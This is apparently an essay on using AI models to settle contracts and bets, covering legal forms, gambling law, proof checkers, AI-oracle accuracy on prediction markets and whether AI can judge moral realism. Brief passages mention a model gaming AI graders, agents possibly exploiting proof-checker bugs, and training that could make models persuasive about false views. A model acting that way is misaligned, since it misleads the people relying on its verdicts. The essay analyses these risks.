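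Suppose Ava and Ben's chosen model also invents its sources. If their contract doesn't mention sources, Ben would struggle to show that the procedure wasn't followed, because he agreed to accept what this model wrote. But he would have an excellent case if the contract required every source to be real. So they should include that requirement and have somebody check the citations before the verdict becomes final.

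But they shouldn't add a long list of such requirements, because each one gives the loser another possible departure to find. The gasoil inspector's finding failed over his choice of method, even though that method made his test more accurate. The contract could say which faults cancel the verdict and which only require the parties to run the model again. It could also set a short deadline for objections. English arbitration law has a somewhat similar rule. Mayer Brown notes that a party who takes part without objecting usually can't complain later about a fault that reasonable diligence would have revealed.

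#### A case that settled nothing

An American court had an earlier chance to rule on the subject. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, won an arbitration against a customer named LaPaglia in January 2025. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel it. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* quotes the petition, which alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role to Artificial Intelligence". The award contained facts that neither side had put in evidence. LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

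Some of the evidence was poor. According to the petition, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers pasted a paragraph of the award into ChatGPT and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested an AI, but many lawyers write that way too. The facts from outside the record were a much better reason for suspicion, just as the invented cases were in Quebec.

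In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition without weighing any of this, because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it there on other grounds, Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports. An American federal court might also dismiss a dispute over a small deal between Ava and Ben, so they should name a court that will have the power to hear it.

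### Three ways to write the contract

Ava and Ben could also avoid giving the model a legal role by writing a contract that makes payment due if model M answers yes to a stated prompt on a stated date. Businesses often agree to payments that depend on a specified event. Under Amazon's investment agreement with OpenAI, a "Mandatory Funding Event" obliges Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. The public version of the agreement doesn't show what the event is, but the two companies presumably know.

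| Form | What a court would ask | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as arbitrator | Did the model follow the agreed procedure, and was it fair? | If courts accept it as an award, the winner can enforce it in most countries | Some laws require a human arbitrator |
| AI as expert | Did the model answer the question put to it, as instructed? | The model needs no hearing and owes no reasons unless the contract says so | No court has settled whether a program can be an expert, and a judge may interpret the question |
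| Plain condition | Did model M answer yes? | Nobody has to treat the model as a person with duties | The contract has to cover every detail of how to run the model |

The plain condition looks the safest of these for Ava and Ben. A judge would only have to find out what a program printed, which is much easier than deciding whether it behaved fairly. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so if the condition refers only to "model M", Ben might run it ten times and bring the one "no" to court. The contract needs to specify who runs the model, how many times and with what settings, and how to combine the answers. Judges may infer a ban on tampering even if the contract lacks one, but after the Mango case it would be unwise to rely on that.

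The model may also be unavailable when the date comes. English courts can sometimes rescue a contract when its method for settling a term fails. In *Sudbrook Trading Estate v Eggleton* (1982), tenants had the right to buy their premises at a price set by two valuers, but the landlords refused to appoint theirs. The House of Lords had the price fixed another way, because the contract was for a fair price and the valuers were only a means of finding it. A court could hardly do the same for Ava and Ben's deal about moral realism, because they chose that model for their trust in it and no court could supply a fair answer in its place. Their deal would probably lapse unless they had named a substitute.

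A combination of forms would probably work best. The contract could keep the plain condition but appoint a human expert, perhaps an accountant or a notary, to run the model and certify its answer. If she copied down the wrong answer, anyone could compare her certificate with the stored output, so the exception for manifest error would be useful again. Ava and Ben could send every other dispute, including whether Ben has to pay, to a human arbitrator whose award courts abroad would enforce. If they also want a voiding clause, they should say whether the expert or the arbitrator applies it.

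### Is it a bet?

A verdict that satisfies the contract is of little use if the law won't enforce the contract. Ava and Ben's contract sounds very much like gambling, because who pays whom depends on the answer to an uncertain question.

In Great Britain, a deal that depends on whether moral realism is true is almost certainly a bet. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include a bet on "whether anything is or is not true". The Act also made gambling contracts enforceable, after more than 150 years in which they were not. Two people who bet outside a business don't need a licence, but a company that set up a market in such deals probably would. This matters for Ava, who needs a large market to get more than about a twofold gain.

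New York is much stricter. Its law forbids wagers on any "unknown or contingent event" and makes the contracts void. A loser can even sue the winner or whoever held the money to recover his stake, even if the holder has already paid it out. Escrow would protect Ava poorly there, because Ben could sue both her and the escrow agent after he lost and the agent paid her.

Ava might reply that her purchase is more like insurance, since she has a serious reason to want resources if moral realism is true. The usual test in insurance law is whether the buyer would suffer a loss if the event happened, as a homeowner does when a fire destroys the roof. If philosophers vindicated Ava, she would lose only the chance to do more good, and a judge might well think that isn't the kind of loss that counts.

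In the United States, federal law may also treat a private bet on an economic outcome such as world growth as a swap. People without large investments may trade this type of financial contract only on a regulated exchange. A bet on a question with no commercial consequences is less likely to count as a swap, so a bet on moral realism might avoid this restriction. The parties can make enforcement more likely by choosing a favourable law in the contract, but a court elsewhere may refuse to apply that law if local gambling rules forbid the bet.

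### Promising money that doesn't exist yet

Ben might stake wealth he expects to receive only after an intelligence explosion. Whether he can do that depends heavily on how people come to own that wealth. Forethought considers three possibilities.

Governments might auction new resources, such as the energy of distant stars, as they already auction radio frequencies. This is the easiest case because Ava and Ben could put ordinary money in escrow today, and the winner would use it to bid. Radio frequencies show that such a market can grow from an idea that people treated as a joke when it was first seriously proposed. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions. Before the auctions began, a new phone company could in principle have made a deal with an established one about whether they would happen.

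Governments might instead give every citizen an equal claim. If those claims became worth far more than everything people own now, a stake of today's money would be trivial, and Ava and Ben would have to promise part of the windfall itself. The usual common-law bar on assigning income from a future contract might prevent this.

This obstacle may be smaller than it sounds. An assignment transfers a right immediately, so a person can't assign a right he doesn't have, but he can promise to pay later. English courts have held since the nineteenth century that if a seller takes payment for property he expects to acquire, the buyer's claim attaches to it once the seller acquires it. In the United States, Fernando Tatis Jr. also promised future income, and courts have so far upheld his deal. Ben would struggle to argue that his promise was void only because the money came later.

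The greater danger is that the rules for the windfall will stop Ben from keeping his promise. Laws often protect people by preventing them from signing away guaranteed income, and a government that gave everyone a share of the stars might well do the same. Ben could also go bankrupt before the windfall arrived, and bankruptcy might cancel his promise along with his other debts. Ava can't remove these risks by choosing a better resolver, but she can ask for part of the stake in money Ben has now and pay less for the part that depends on future law.

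Finally, nobody may be able to trade the new resources, perhaps because a public body manages them for everyone. Ava and Ben might then trade political influence, with each agreeing to support the other's cause if the verdict favored it. Most democracies forbid selling votes, but Forethought notes that swapping them is effectively legal in the United States. It knows of no precedent for a swap that depends on an uncertain outcome. With a secret ballot, Ava would also have no way to check that Ben had voted as promised.

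## How accurately do AI models settle questions that can be checked?

A court will probably hold Ava and Ben to a model's answer even if it is wrong, so they need to know roughly how often models are wrong. Researchers can measure that only on questions whose answers can be checked. The easiest to check are in mathematics, where an answer can come with a proof.

### When the answer is a proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) notes that he released no paper, only code in Lean, a language that spells out each step of a proof so that a program can check it. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*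 (2026) says the code is probably longer than everything people had ever written in Lean. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that two days after publication, nobody yet understood the proof.

Mathematicians could still be sure the proof was correct. Within a day, the communities behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept every step. One of those programs took less than half an hour, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

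A set of proof checkers could therefore act as the resolver for the XYZ conjecture. The contract would contain formal statements of the conjecture and its negation, and specify who pays depending on which one the checkers accept a proof of. The deal would lapse if neither proof arrived in time. The parties wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Even a model that Ava had trained to favour her could supply it, because the checkers would reject an invalid proof.

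The checkers can't tell whether the formal statement matches the question the parties had in mind. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the drafter of a Lean version left out "greater than 2", the statement would be false, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Someone could prove its negation in a few lines, every checker would accept the proof, and the wrong person would pay. This couldn't easily happen with the Riemann hypothesis because, as KIberblick points out, the formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't adapt it to suit his proof. A little-known conjecture from Ava's research wouldn't already have a vetted formal statement. She and Ben should put the Lean text itself in the contract, along with the versions of Lean and Mathlib it relies on. Before they sign, they could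 pay a specialist to look for an easy way to prove or refute it.

A dishonest party could also hide an assumption by adding the conjecture as an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. Sutherland confirmed that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a contract should require the same limit.

Bugs in the checkers are a further risk. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs people found in proof checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being told to, but the loser of a million-dollar deal would have a much stronger motive to try. If the contract requires several separately written checkers to agree, a forged proof has to get past all of them. At least one checker should have a formal proof of its own correctness, as Breitner's does.

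The word "proved" also needs a definition. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is withholding the money for now, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Its rules require that mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. That is sensible for a prize, but Ava and Ben only want to know whether their conjecture is true. If their contract just said "proved", the loser could cite the institute and argue that the conjecture had not been proved yet.

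### When the answer is in the news

Most contracts depend on events, so an AI resolver has to work from reports of what happened. Two companies that run oracles have published trials of their own systems. In Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was tested on 1,660 Polymarket markets that had each drawn more than $100,000 in trading. It matched the official outcome in 89.3 percent of them, with 99.7 percent accuracy on sports but only about 85 percent on cryptocurrency and politics. It did badly on questions about timing and on counts that news sites rarely keep, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

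UMA (2025) tested a bot on over 3,000 markets, where it published recommendations alongside the human proposers. It was right about 78 percent of the time. Leaving out "too early" and 50:50 results raises the figure to 95 percent, and UMA attributes the gap to the bot's design, which avoids any answer it can't fully support. That kind of mistake would do Ava and Ben little harm, since they can ask again later. The bot was right 99.3 percent of the time on sports and asset prices, where it wrote a small program to fetch the figure from an official source, but only 72 percent of the time on how often a politician would say a certain word.

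UMA compares these results with its human proposers, whose answers went undisputed 98.2 percent of the time. An undisputed answer can still be wrong, but a later survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports this figure as the accuracy of human answers. The bot also used traders' predictions. In a second post, UMA (2025) explains that one component rejects any answer when the market price puts the opposite outcome at 85 percent or more. A private deal between Ava and Ben has no market price to check, and in a public market someone could manipulate the price to block a correct answer.

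An academic test produced lower scores. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that had closed since May 2025. The OpenAI model appears as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and as GPT-4o in its results tables. For each question, all three models read the same set of up to ten web sources. Each model answered 81 or 82 percent of the questions correctly, while always answering No would have scored 59 percent. Accuracy was about 93 percent on sports and finance, but the models' combined vote was right on only 58 percent of questions about companies.

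One question the models got wrong asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the packet contained only old forecasts, and all three models answered No. Another asked whether the first budget reconciliation law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources pointed to about $825 billion, but none confirmed that the bill had become law, so the models again answered No. In both cases, the packet lacked the deciding fact, and the models couldn't report that because the prompt allowed only Yes or No. A null verdict would have been the right response until somebody found a better source.

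### Why three models are little better than one

Combining the models' answers barely improved accuracy, although Kota had hoped that the models would correct each other. The best single model was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for a simple majority vote and 83.4 percent for a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence. The weighted vote's gain over the best single model is about 12 questions out of 1,189.

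A vote corrects one model's mistake only if the other two get the question right. In Kota's data, they often didn't. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the models failed on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time. The table below shows the calculated effect for three models that each get 18 of 100 questions wrong. The last column uses a correlation of 0.6 and Kota's finding that all three models were wrong together on nearly 10 of every 100 questions.

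| | Unrelated errors | Errors as correlated as Kota's |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's mistakes when it works alone | 18 | 18 |
| Mistakes that B and C outvote | 12.1 | 3.4 |
| Correct answers from A that B and C outvote | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Mistakes left after the vote | 8.6 | 17.1 |

The vote would remove more than half of the mistakes if the errors were unrelated, but when the errors are correlated, it corrects about three mistakes and adds between two and three new ones.

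There is a general formula for this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses it to estimate how many independent judges a panel is really worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. For Kota's three models, with r at about 0.6, the answer is 3/2.2, or roughly 1.4. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on judgements about the meaning of sentences. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. On one set of questions, the panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The correct answers in this test were the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be cases where the crowd was wrong.

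In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Stronger models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. A panel of models is therefore a poor way to improve on the best one available. It is more useful as a warning, since disagreement shows that somebody should check the answer again.

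Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy after this debate was only about 76 percent. Kota concludes that confidently wrong models persuaded the others to abandon correct answers, but the study's counts don't fit that explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two correct answers can't explain a seven-point drop in accuracy. The models must have been less accurate before the debate began. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80 percent of the time, against 88 percent in the trial without debate. Some other difference, perhaps in the prompts, probably caused most of the drop, and the debate itself seems to have had little effect.

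### Matching a disputed vote

Kalshi's questions mostly had clear outcomes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang chose harder cases, 259 Polymarket markets that resolved after traders disputed them. They asked five models to apply the rules to each market, ran each model three times and took its majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with UMA's ruling | Same answer in all three runs |
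|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 71.4% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o changed its answer between runs on more than a third of the markets (last column). If a contract had named GPT-4o to settle one of these questions, the losing party could often have shown a judge a conflicting answer.

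A model's rate of agreement with UMA can overstate or understate its accuracy, because UMA's voters make mistakes. They ruled wrongly on the Ukrainian mineral deal, for example, and a model that reproduced that ruling would have gained a point for it. Suppose the voters were wrong in 10 of 100 yes-or-no disputes, and a model disagreed with them in 10. The model was right every time if those are the same 10 disputes, and wrong in 20 if none of them overlap. In this example, a model with 90 percent agreement could have an accuracy anywhere from 80 to 100 percent.

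The models may also have seen the results, because they could search the web. Wen, Zhou and Huang told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a search could still return later articles, and any story about the angry Zelensky bettors would reveal that UMA had ruled No. Kota's design was safer because it filtered sources by publication date before the models saw them. A fair test of a resolver on disputed markets would also filter sources by date, and would compare the models' answers with those of a panel of careful readers who had no bets, as well as with UMA's.

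The same study tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone. Half of the 1,098 markets had led to a dispute, so guessing would score 50 percent. The four models scored between 40 and 57 percent. The study concludes that disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports, which a reader of the rules can't see in advance. Asking a model whether a contract looks clear therefore probably protects less well against disputes than testing the wording on hypothetical verdicts.

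### Newer models still avoid the null verdict

Most of the models in these studies were small or already old when tested. The company FutureSearch used stronger ones in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked a random 100 of the answers and found four errors. The company estimates an error rate of 4.9 percent, plausibly between about 2 and 10 percent.

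That is much better than Kota's 17 percent, but the questions were easier to settle. AI agents had drafted 14,073 questions, and the company kept only those that other agents rated as unambiguous and resolvable. Ava and Ben can rewrite their question until it passes a similar test. But if the event had only a 10 percent chance of happening, even a 5 percent error rate would make about a third of Yes verdicts false.

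Two of the four errors were missed null verdicts. The expert thought 3 of the 100 questions had no valid answer, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The system caught only one of the three. Across all 1,499 questions, it returned five null verdicts, whereas the expert's rate implies about 45. All five came from Claude and none from the Gemini agents. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source. A contract can counter this by requiring the model to quote the passage that settles the question and name the rule that allows it, and to return a null verdict if it can't do both.

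Models have improved since Gemini 3 Pro, and the newest ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Before they sign, parties can test a candidate model on a few hundred settled questions like their own, including some whose correct verdict is null, and count its errors.

### When a person should take over

Escalation means passing a doubtful case from a cheap resolver to a slower, more trusted one. It works only if the cheap resolver's output shows which cases are doubtful. Kota tested two signals: whether the three models agreed, and whether their average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

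| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.9% correct (563 questions) | 75.4% correct (415 questions) |
| One disagrees | 56.5% correct (46 questions) | 58.2% correct (165 questions) |

The models' confidence is a strong indicator of whether they are right when they all agree, but almost no help when they disagree. The majority answer was wrong on 203 questions. Escalating every split vote would have caught 89 of these mistakes, and also escalating the less confident unanimous answers would have caught another 102. Only 12 mistakes would have remained among the 563 questions left to the models.

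Under this rule, people must still settle 53 percent of the questions. Bosse and colleagues found that careful checking took an expert 13 minutes per question on average. At that speed, checking all 1,189 of Kota's questions would take about 258 hours, and checking only the 53 percent would take about 136. The rule's true accuracy may also be lower than 97.9 percent, because Kota chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions, and many of those were different outcomes of a single market. A platform should set its cut-off on one group of markets and test it on another.

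That saving matters to a company with thousands of small markets, but hardly to Ava and Ben, who have one large deal. If their question can be checked, they should pay someone to spend the 13 minutes checking it, however confident the models are. Agreement among the models also can't show that a document they all read is false, a weakness that Kota leaves for future work.

Some questions can be settled with very little human help. Proof checkers can settle a conjecture once an expert has approved its formal statement. A program can read a match score or a closing price from a source named in the contract, which is safer than asking a language model to search for it. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* claims that the company's price data is reliable enough to settle bets with no time for disputes. Leaving no time for disputes may be acceptable for a small bet on bitcoin's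 price over the next five minutes, but not for a large bet on a thinly traded token like Mango's.

For other events with an official record, such as a certified election, an AI resolver can give the first answer and a person can check the source. The same applies to growth figures, because someone has to confirm which estimate the contract meant. Questions about counting, exact timing or a company's private actions should go from the start to a person, who can use the AI for research, because the models failed most on these questions. Chainlink is still building a system that would combine AI models with other data to settle what it calls more subjective markets.

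Disputes over wording need a person with authority to interpret the contract, such as the arbitrator Ava and Ben have already named. If the arbitrator can't find a meaning that both parties accepted when they signed, the contract should let her return the stakes.

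## Can an AI settle a question that nobody can check?

Researchers can count how often a model gets an election or a share price wrong, but nobody can do that for moral realism. If Ava and Ben's model answers yes, Ben will hand over his stake without ever learning whether the answer was right. Forethought describes a version of the deal in which payment depends on whether "extensive AI reflection concludes that moral realism is roughly correct". People could interpret that conclusion in at least three ways, and Ben would have a different complaint under each.

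### What the loser could complain about

The model might have reached its verdict by discovering that moral facts exist. If so, Ben lost a fair bet, and Ava has more resources in the one case where she badly wanted them. Ben could complain only that the model had made a mistake, and he couldn't prove it.

The model's answer might instead describe what people would conclude about moral realism if they heard every argument and had unlimited time to think. Ben can reasonably ask which people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that the right way to do philosophy, especially ethics, may depend partly on contingent facts about human psychology, and that different people might reach different views through reflection. If Ben would have answered no after the same reflection, he has paid because other people would answer yes.

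Or the verdict might be mainly a product of training. The model learned from a great deal of philosophical writing, its developer then rewarded some answers over others, and a model trained differently would have said no. Philosophers make a similar objection to human morality, called an evolutionary debunking argument. If evolution gave people moral beliefs that helped them survive, whether or not those beliefs were true, then having the beliefs is little reason to think them true. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines what such arguments mean for the design of AI systems. Applied to a resolver, the argument leaves Ben with no reason to believe the verdict, though it doesn't show that the verdict is false.

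This last possibility is worse for Ava than for Ben. Suppose the model would answer yes 60 percent of the time whether or not moral realism is true. Ben could still get fair terms. If he owes Ava 30 units on a yes and she owes him 45 on a no, neither loses on average. But Ava would then expect to hold the same 50 units whether or not moral realism is true, so she would have no reason to sign.

Training produces every answer a model gives, just as education shapes every philosopher's opinions, and some training leads to true beliefs. Ava and Ben can't settle in advance whether training will have led their model to a true answer, but they can decide which objections to allow. If they agree to accept whatever the named model concludes, Ben can object only to tampering or to a mistake in running it. If they care about what reflection would conclude, they could let him cancel the deal by showing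 that other models they had both approved reached the opposite answer.

### How philosophers divide

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The rest were undecided or gave another answer, such as that the question was too unclear. In the 2009 survey, the figures were 56 and 28 percent. The organisers didn't define moral realism, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means.

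About 70 percent of philosophers who take a side are realists, so a model that had merely absorbed the majority opinion would answer yes. If Ava and Ben instead asked 11 of those philosophers, chosen at random, a majority would side with Ava about 92 percent of the time. Ben wouldn't sign that deal at a price that assumed he had only a 10 percent chance of losing.

An AI resolver is worth using only if the people relying on it learn more from its verdict than from the survey. A no would at least show that the model hadn't copied the majority, although its developer might have steered it toward that answer. A yes would need good reasons, including an explanation of where the 26 percent who disagree go wrong, and some of them would have to recognise that explanation as a fair challenge to their view.

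### The case that AI can do good philosophy

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, gives "maybe 60%" odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger also argues that even if AIs didn't reach those answers, they would probably get closer than people do.

The argument's first premise is that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that philosophers work by reasoning rather than experiment. A new drug has to wait for clinical trials, but a million AIs could work on a philosophical argument as fast as they could think. This is a good reason to expect AI philosophy to move quickly, though Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it is no reason to expect the philosophy to be right.

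The premise that matters most for Ava and Ben is that people already know things they can't verify. Almost everyone is sure that stars don't vanish when they leave the observable universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with fake evidence of age. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers also know some harder things, for example that logical positivism is false. (Logical positivists held, roughly, that a claim has factual meaning only if logic or experience could confirm it.) People can do some philosophy even though evolution made them clever for other reasons. Developers could aim for philosophical skill in AIs directly, so they should be able to do better than evolution did.

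The easy examples are convincing, but the harder ones are less so. In *My Answers to the Big Questions*, the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis (2021) gives an 80 percent probability that logical positivism is the best theory of knowledge. At least one of these two thoughtful writers is badly wrong about a view they hold confidently. Ava and Ben's question is much more like the one about logical positivism than the one about distant stars.

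Bentham's Bulldog also answers two objections. The first is that people may know moral facts only because those facts depend on human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would make the AI's job easier, because it could find out what people would value under given conditions. The second objection is that a being without feelings might not see why pain is bad. The essay's answer is that models pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that developers could build conscious AIs for the purpose if consciousness were necessary. Neither reply helps Ava and Ben much, because a model that has picked up human intuitions has also picked up the disagreement among them.

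A world with very advanced AI would have an enormous amount of intelligent labour to design better philosophical methods. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this may be circular, since someone might already need to be good at unverifiable questions to recognise a method that works on them.

#### Four routes to a philosopher

The same essay estimates that today's models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. If they simply keep improving, they may come to resemble the sharpest human philosophers. But those philosophers disagree about moral realism, and Bentham's Bulldog expects such AIs to disagree about hard questions too. Ava and Ben would then probably get a null verdict.

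General superintelligence might also bring philosophical skill automatically, but Bentham's Bulldog is unsure, because better reasoning might only make a model's beliefs more consistent with one another, and consistent beliefs can rest on a false starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression of one model, and working out what a user wants isn't philosophy, but it suggests that high intelligence can come without good judgement.

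A more deliberate plan is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best of those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can write, which they often can. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit was an exceptional philosopher without being able to match him. But mistakes accumulate with each step. If each of ten steps had a 95 percent chance of selecting real skill, all ten would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. The grading AIs could also be fooled. Mowshowitz observes that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user intended.

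Bentham's Bulldog writes that arguably the most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer the philosophical questions.

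This is the best of the plans for Ava and Ben, because they could agree to use the winner before anyone knew its opinion of moral realism. But two AIs might forecast elections equally well and still disagree about moral realism, since no election result depends on it. The test would then choose between them for reasons unrelated to Ava and Ben's question. Bentham's Bulldog raises a related worry, that being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

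The academic philosophers Clay and Ontiveros are also optimistic, arguing that AI tools could change philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. But their argument is mainly about philosophers using AI to make progress, which could easily happen without any model becoming reliable enough to decide who gets paid in an agreement or market.

### Why philosophy is hard to train

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, compares AI doing philosophy to AI drawing hands. Image generators used to give people four or six fingers even when their landscapes looked superb. This was fixable because anyone can easily spot a bad hand and photographers can easily supply more pictures of good ones. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai's argument would lead us to expect. Good philosophy is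 also scarce in the training data, but developers can't simply order more of it, and they can't easily tell whether a model is getting better at it.

Carlsmith sees the same difficulty but is more hopeful. Forecasts about the distant future are also hard to grade, but researchers can grade the same forecaster on next month's events. In ethics, researchers never get such feedback, because they can observe that philosophers have come to agree but not whether they were right to. Carlsmith still expects very advanced AIs to be capable of the kind of philosophy people would endorse, and worries more about whether they would do it. Developers could help by collecting excellent examples of philosophical reasoning and studying how models revise their views when they reflect.

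In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai replies that this understates the problem. Human grading seems unsafe to him once a much more capable system is trying to get high grades. If philosophers can't tell a sound argument from a clever bad one, training will reward both equally, or reward the bad one more if it is more pleasant to read. For this reason, *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* warns that training models in philosophy could make them better at persuading people of false positions. Ben and an appeal judge might then find a wrong verdict completely convincing.

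Formal proofs are a partial exception, as the same post notes. If the model set out its argument for moral realism as premises and a conclusion, a proof checker could confirm that the conclusion followed. Ava and Ben should probably ask for this where possible, because it removes one kind of mistake. They would still have to decide whether to believe the premises, which is where realists and anti-realists usually disagree.

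Dai also points out that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict each other so much, and that traditions differ across the world. A model trained mostly on English-language academic philosophy would apply that tradition's standards, and a losing party from another tradition could fairly object. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* identifies a more basic obstacle, that philosophy has no agreed definition of success or failure for an automated system to aim at.

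Much of this dispute depends on whether philosophy is a separate kind of activity from science. Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, argues that the two are continuous. If he is right, a model that reasons well in physics has already learned much of what it needs, and Shulman's plan looks sound. Dai doubts this because people understand how science works far better than how philosophy does. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out Williamson's view but tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. Someone in Ben's position can reasonably give a good record in science some weight, but much less than on a scientific question.

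### How well models judge when there is no answer key

There is no direct test of whether a model is right about moral realism. The closest test is whether its judgement matches that of experts on questions with no official answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score each from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Agreement was 53 percent before discussion. After discussion, it was 68 percent among the scores that the researchers felt strongly about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least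 two points. They estimate that another researcher's scores would favour the same proposal in these pairs 77 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would score 50. The models' scores ranged from about 41 to 60 percent, according to Baig and colleagues, with a margin of error of about 10 points for each model. Luck may explain part of the top score, because the best of a dozen models guessing independently would score about 58 percent on average. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

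Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how closely each one answered it. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough time. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Ava and Ben's model would have much more time, so its judgement might well be better than these scores suggest.

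Models do much better when they can try something and see what happens. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement about which experiments to run and lets models learn from the results. The best model beat the human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split within political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits Dai's argument about feedback. A model gets even less feedback on moral realism than on a research proposal, which somebody can eventually carry out.

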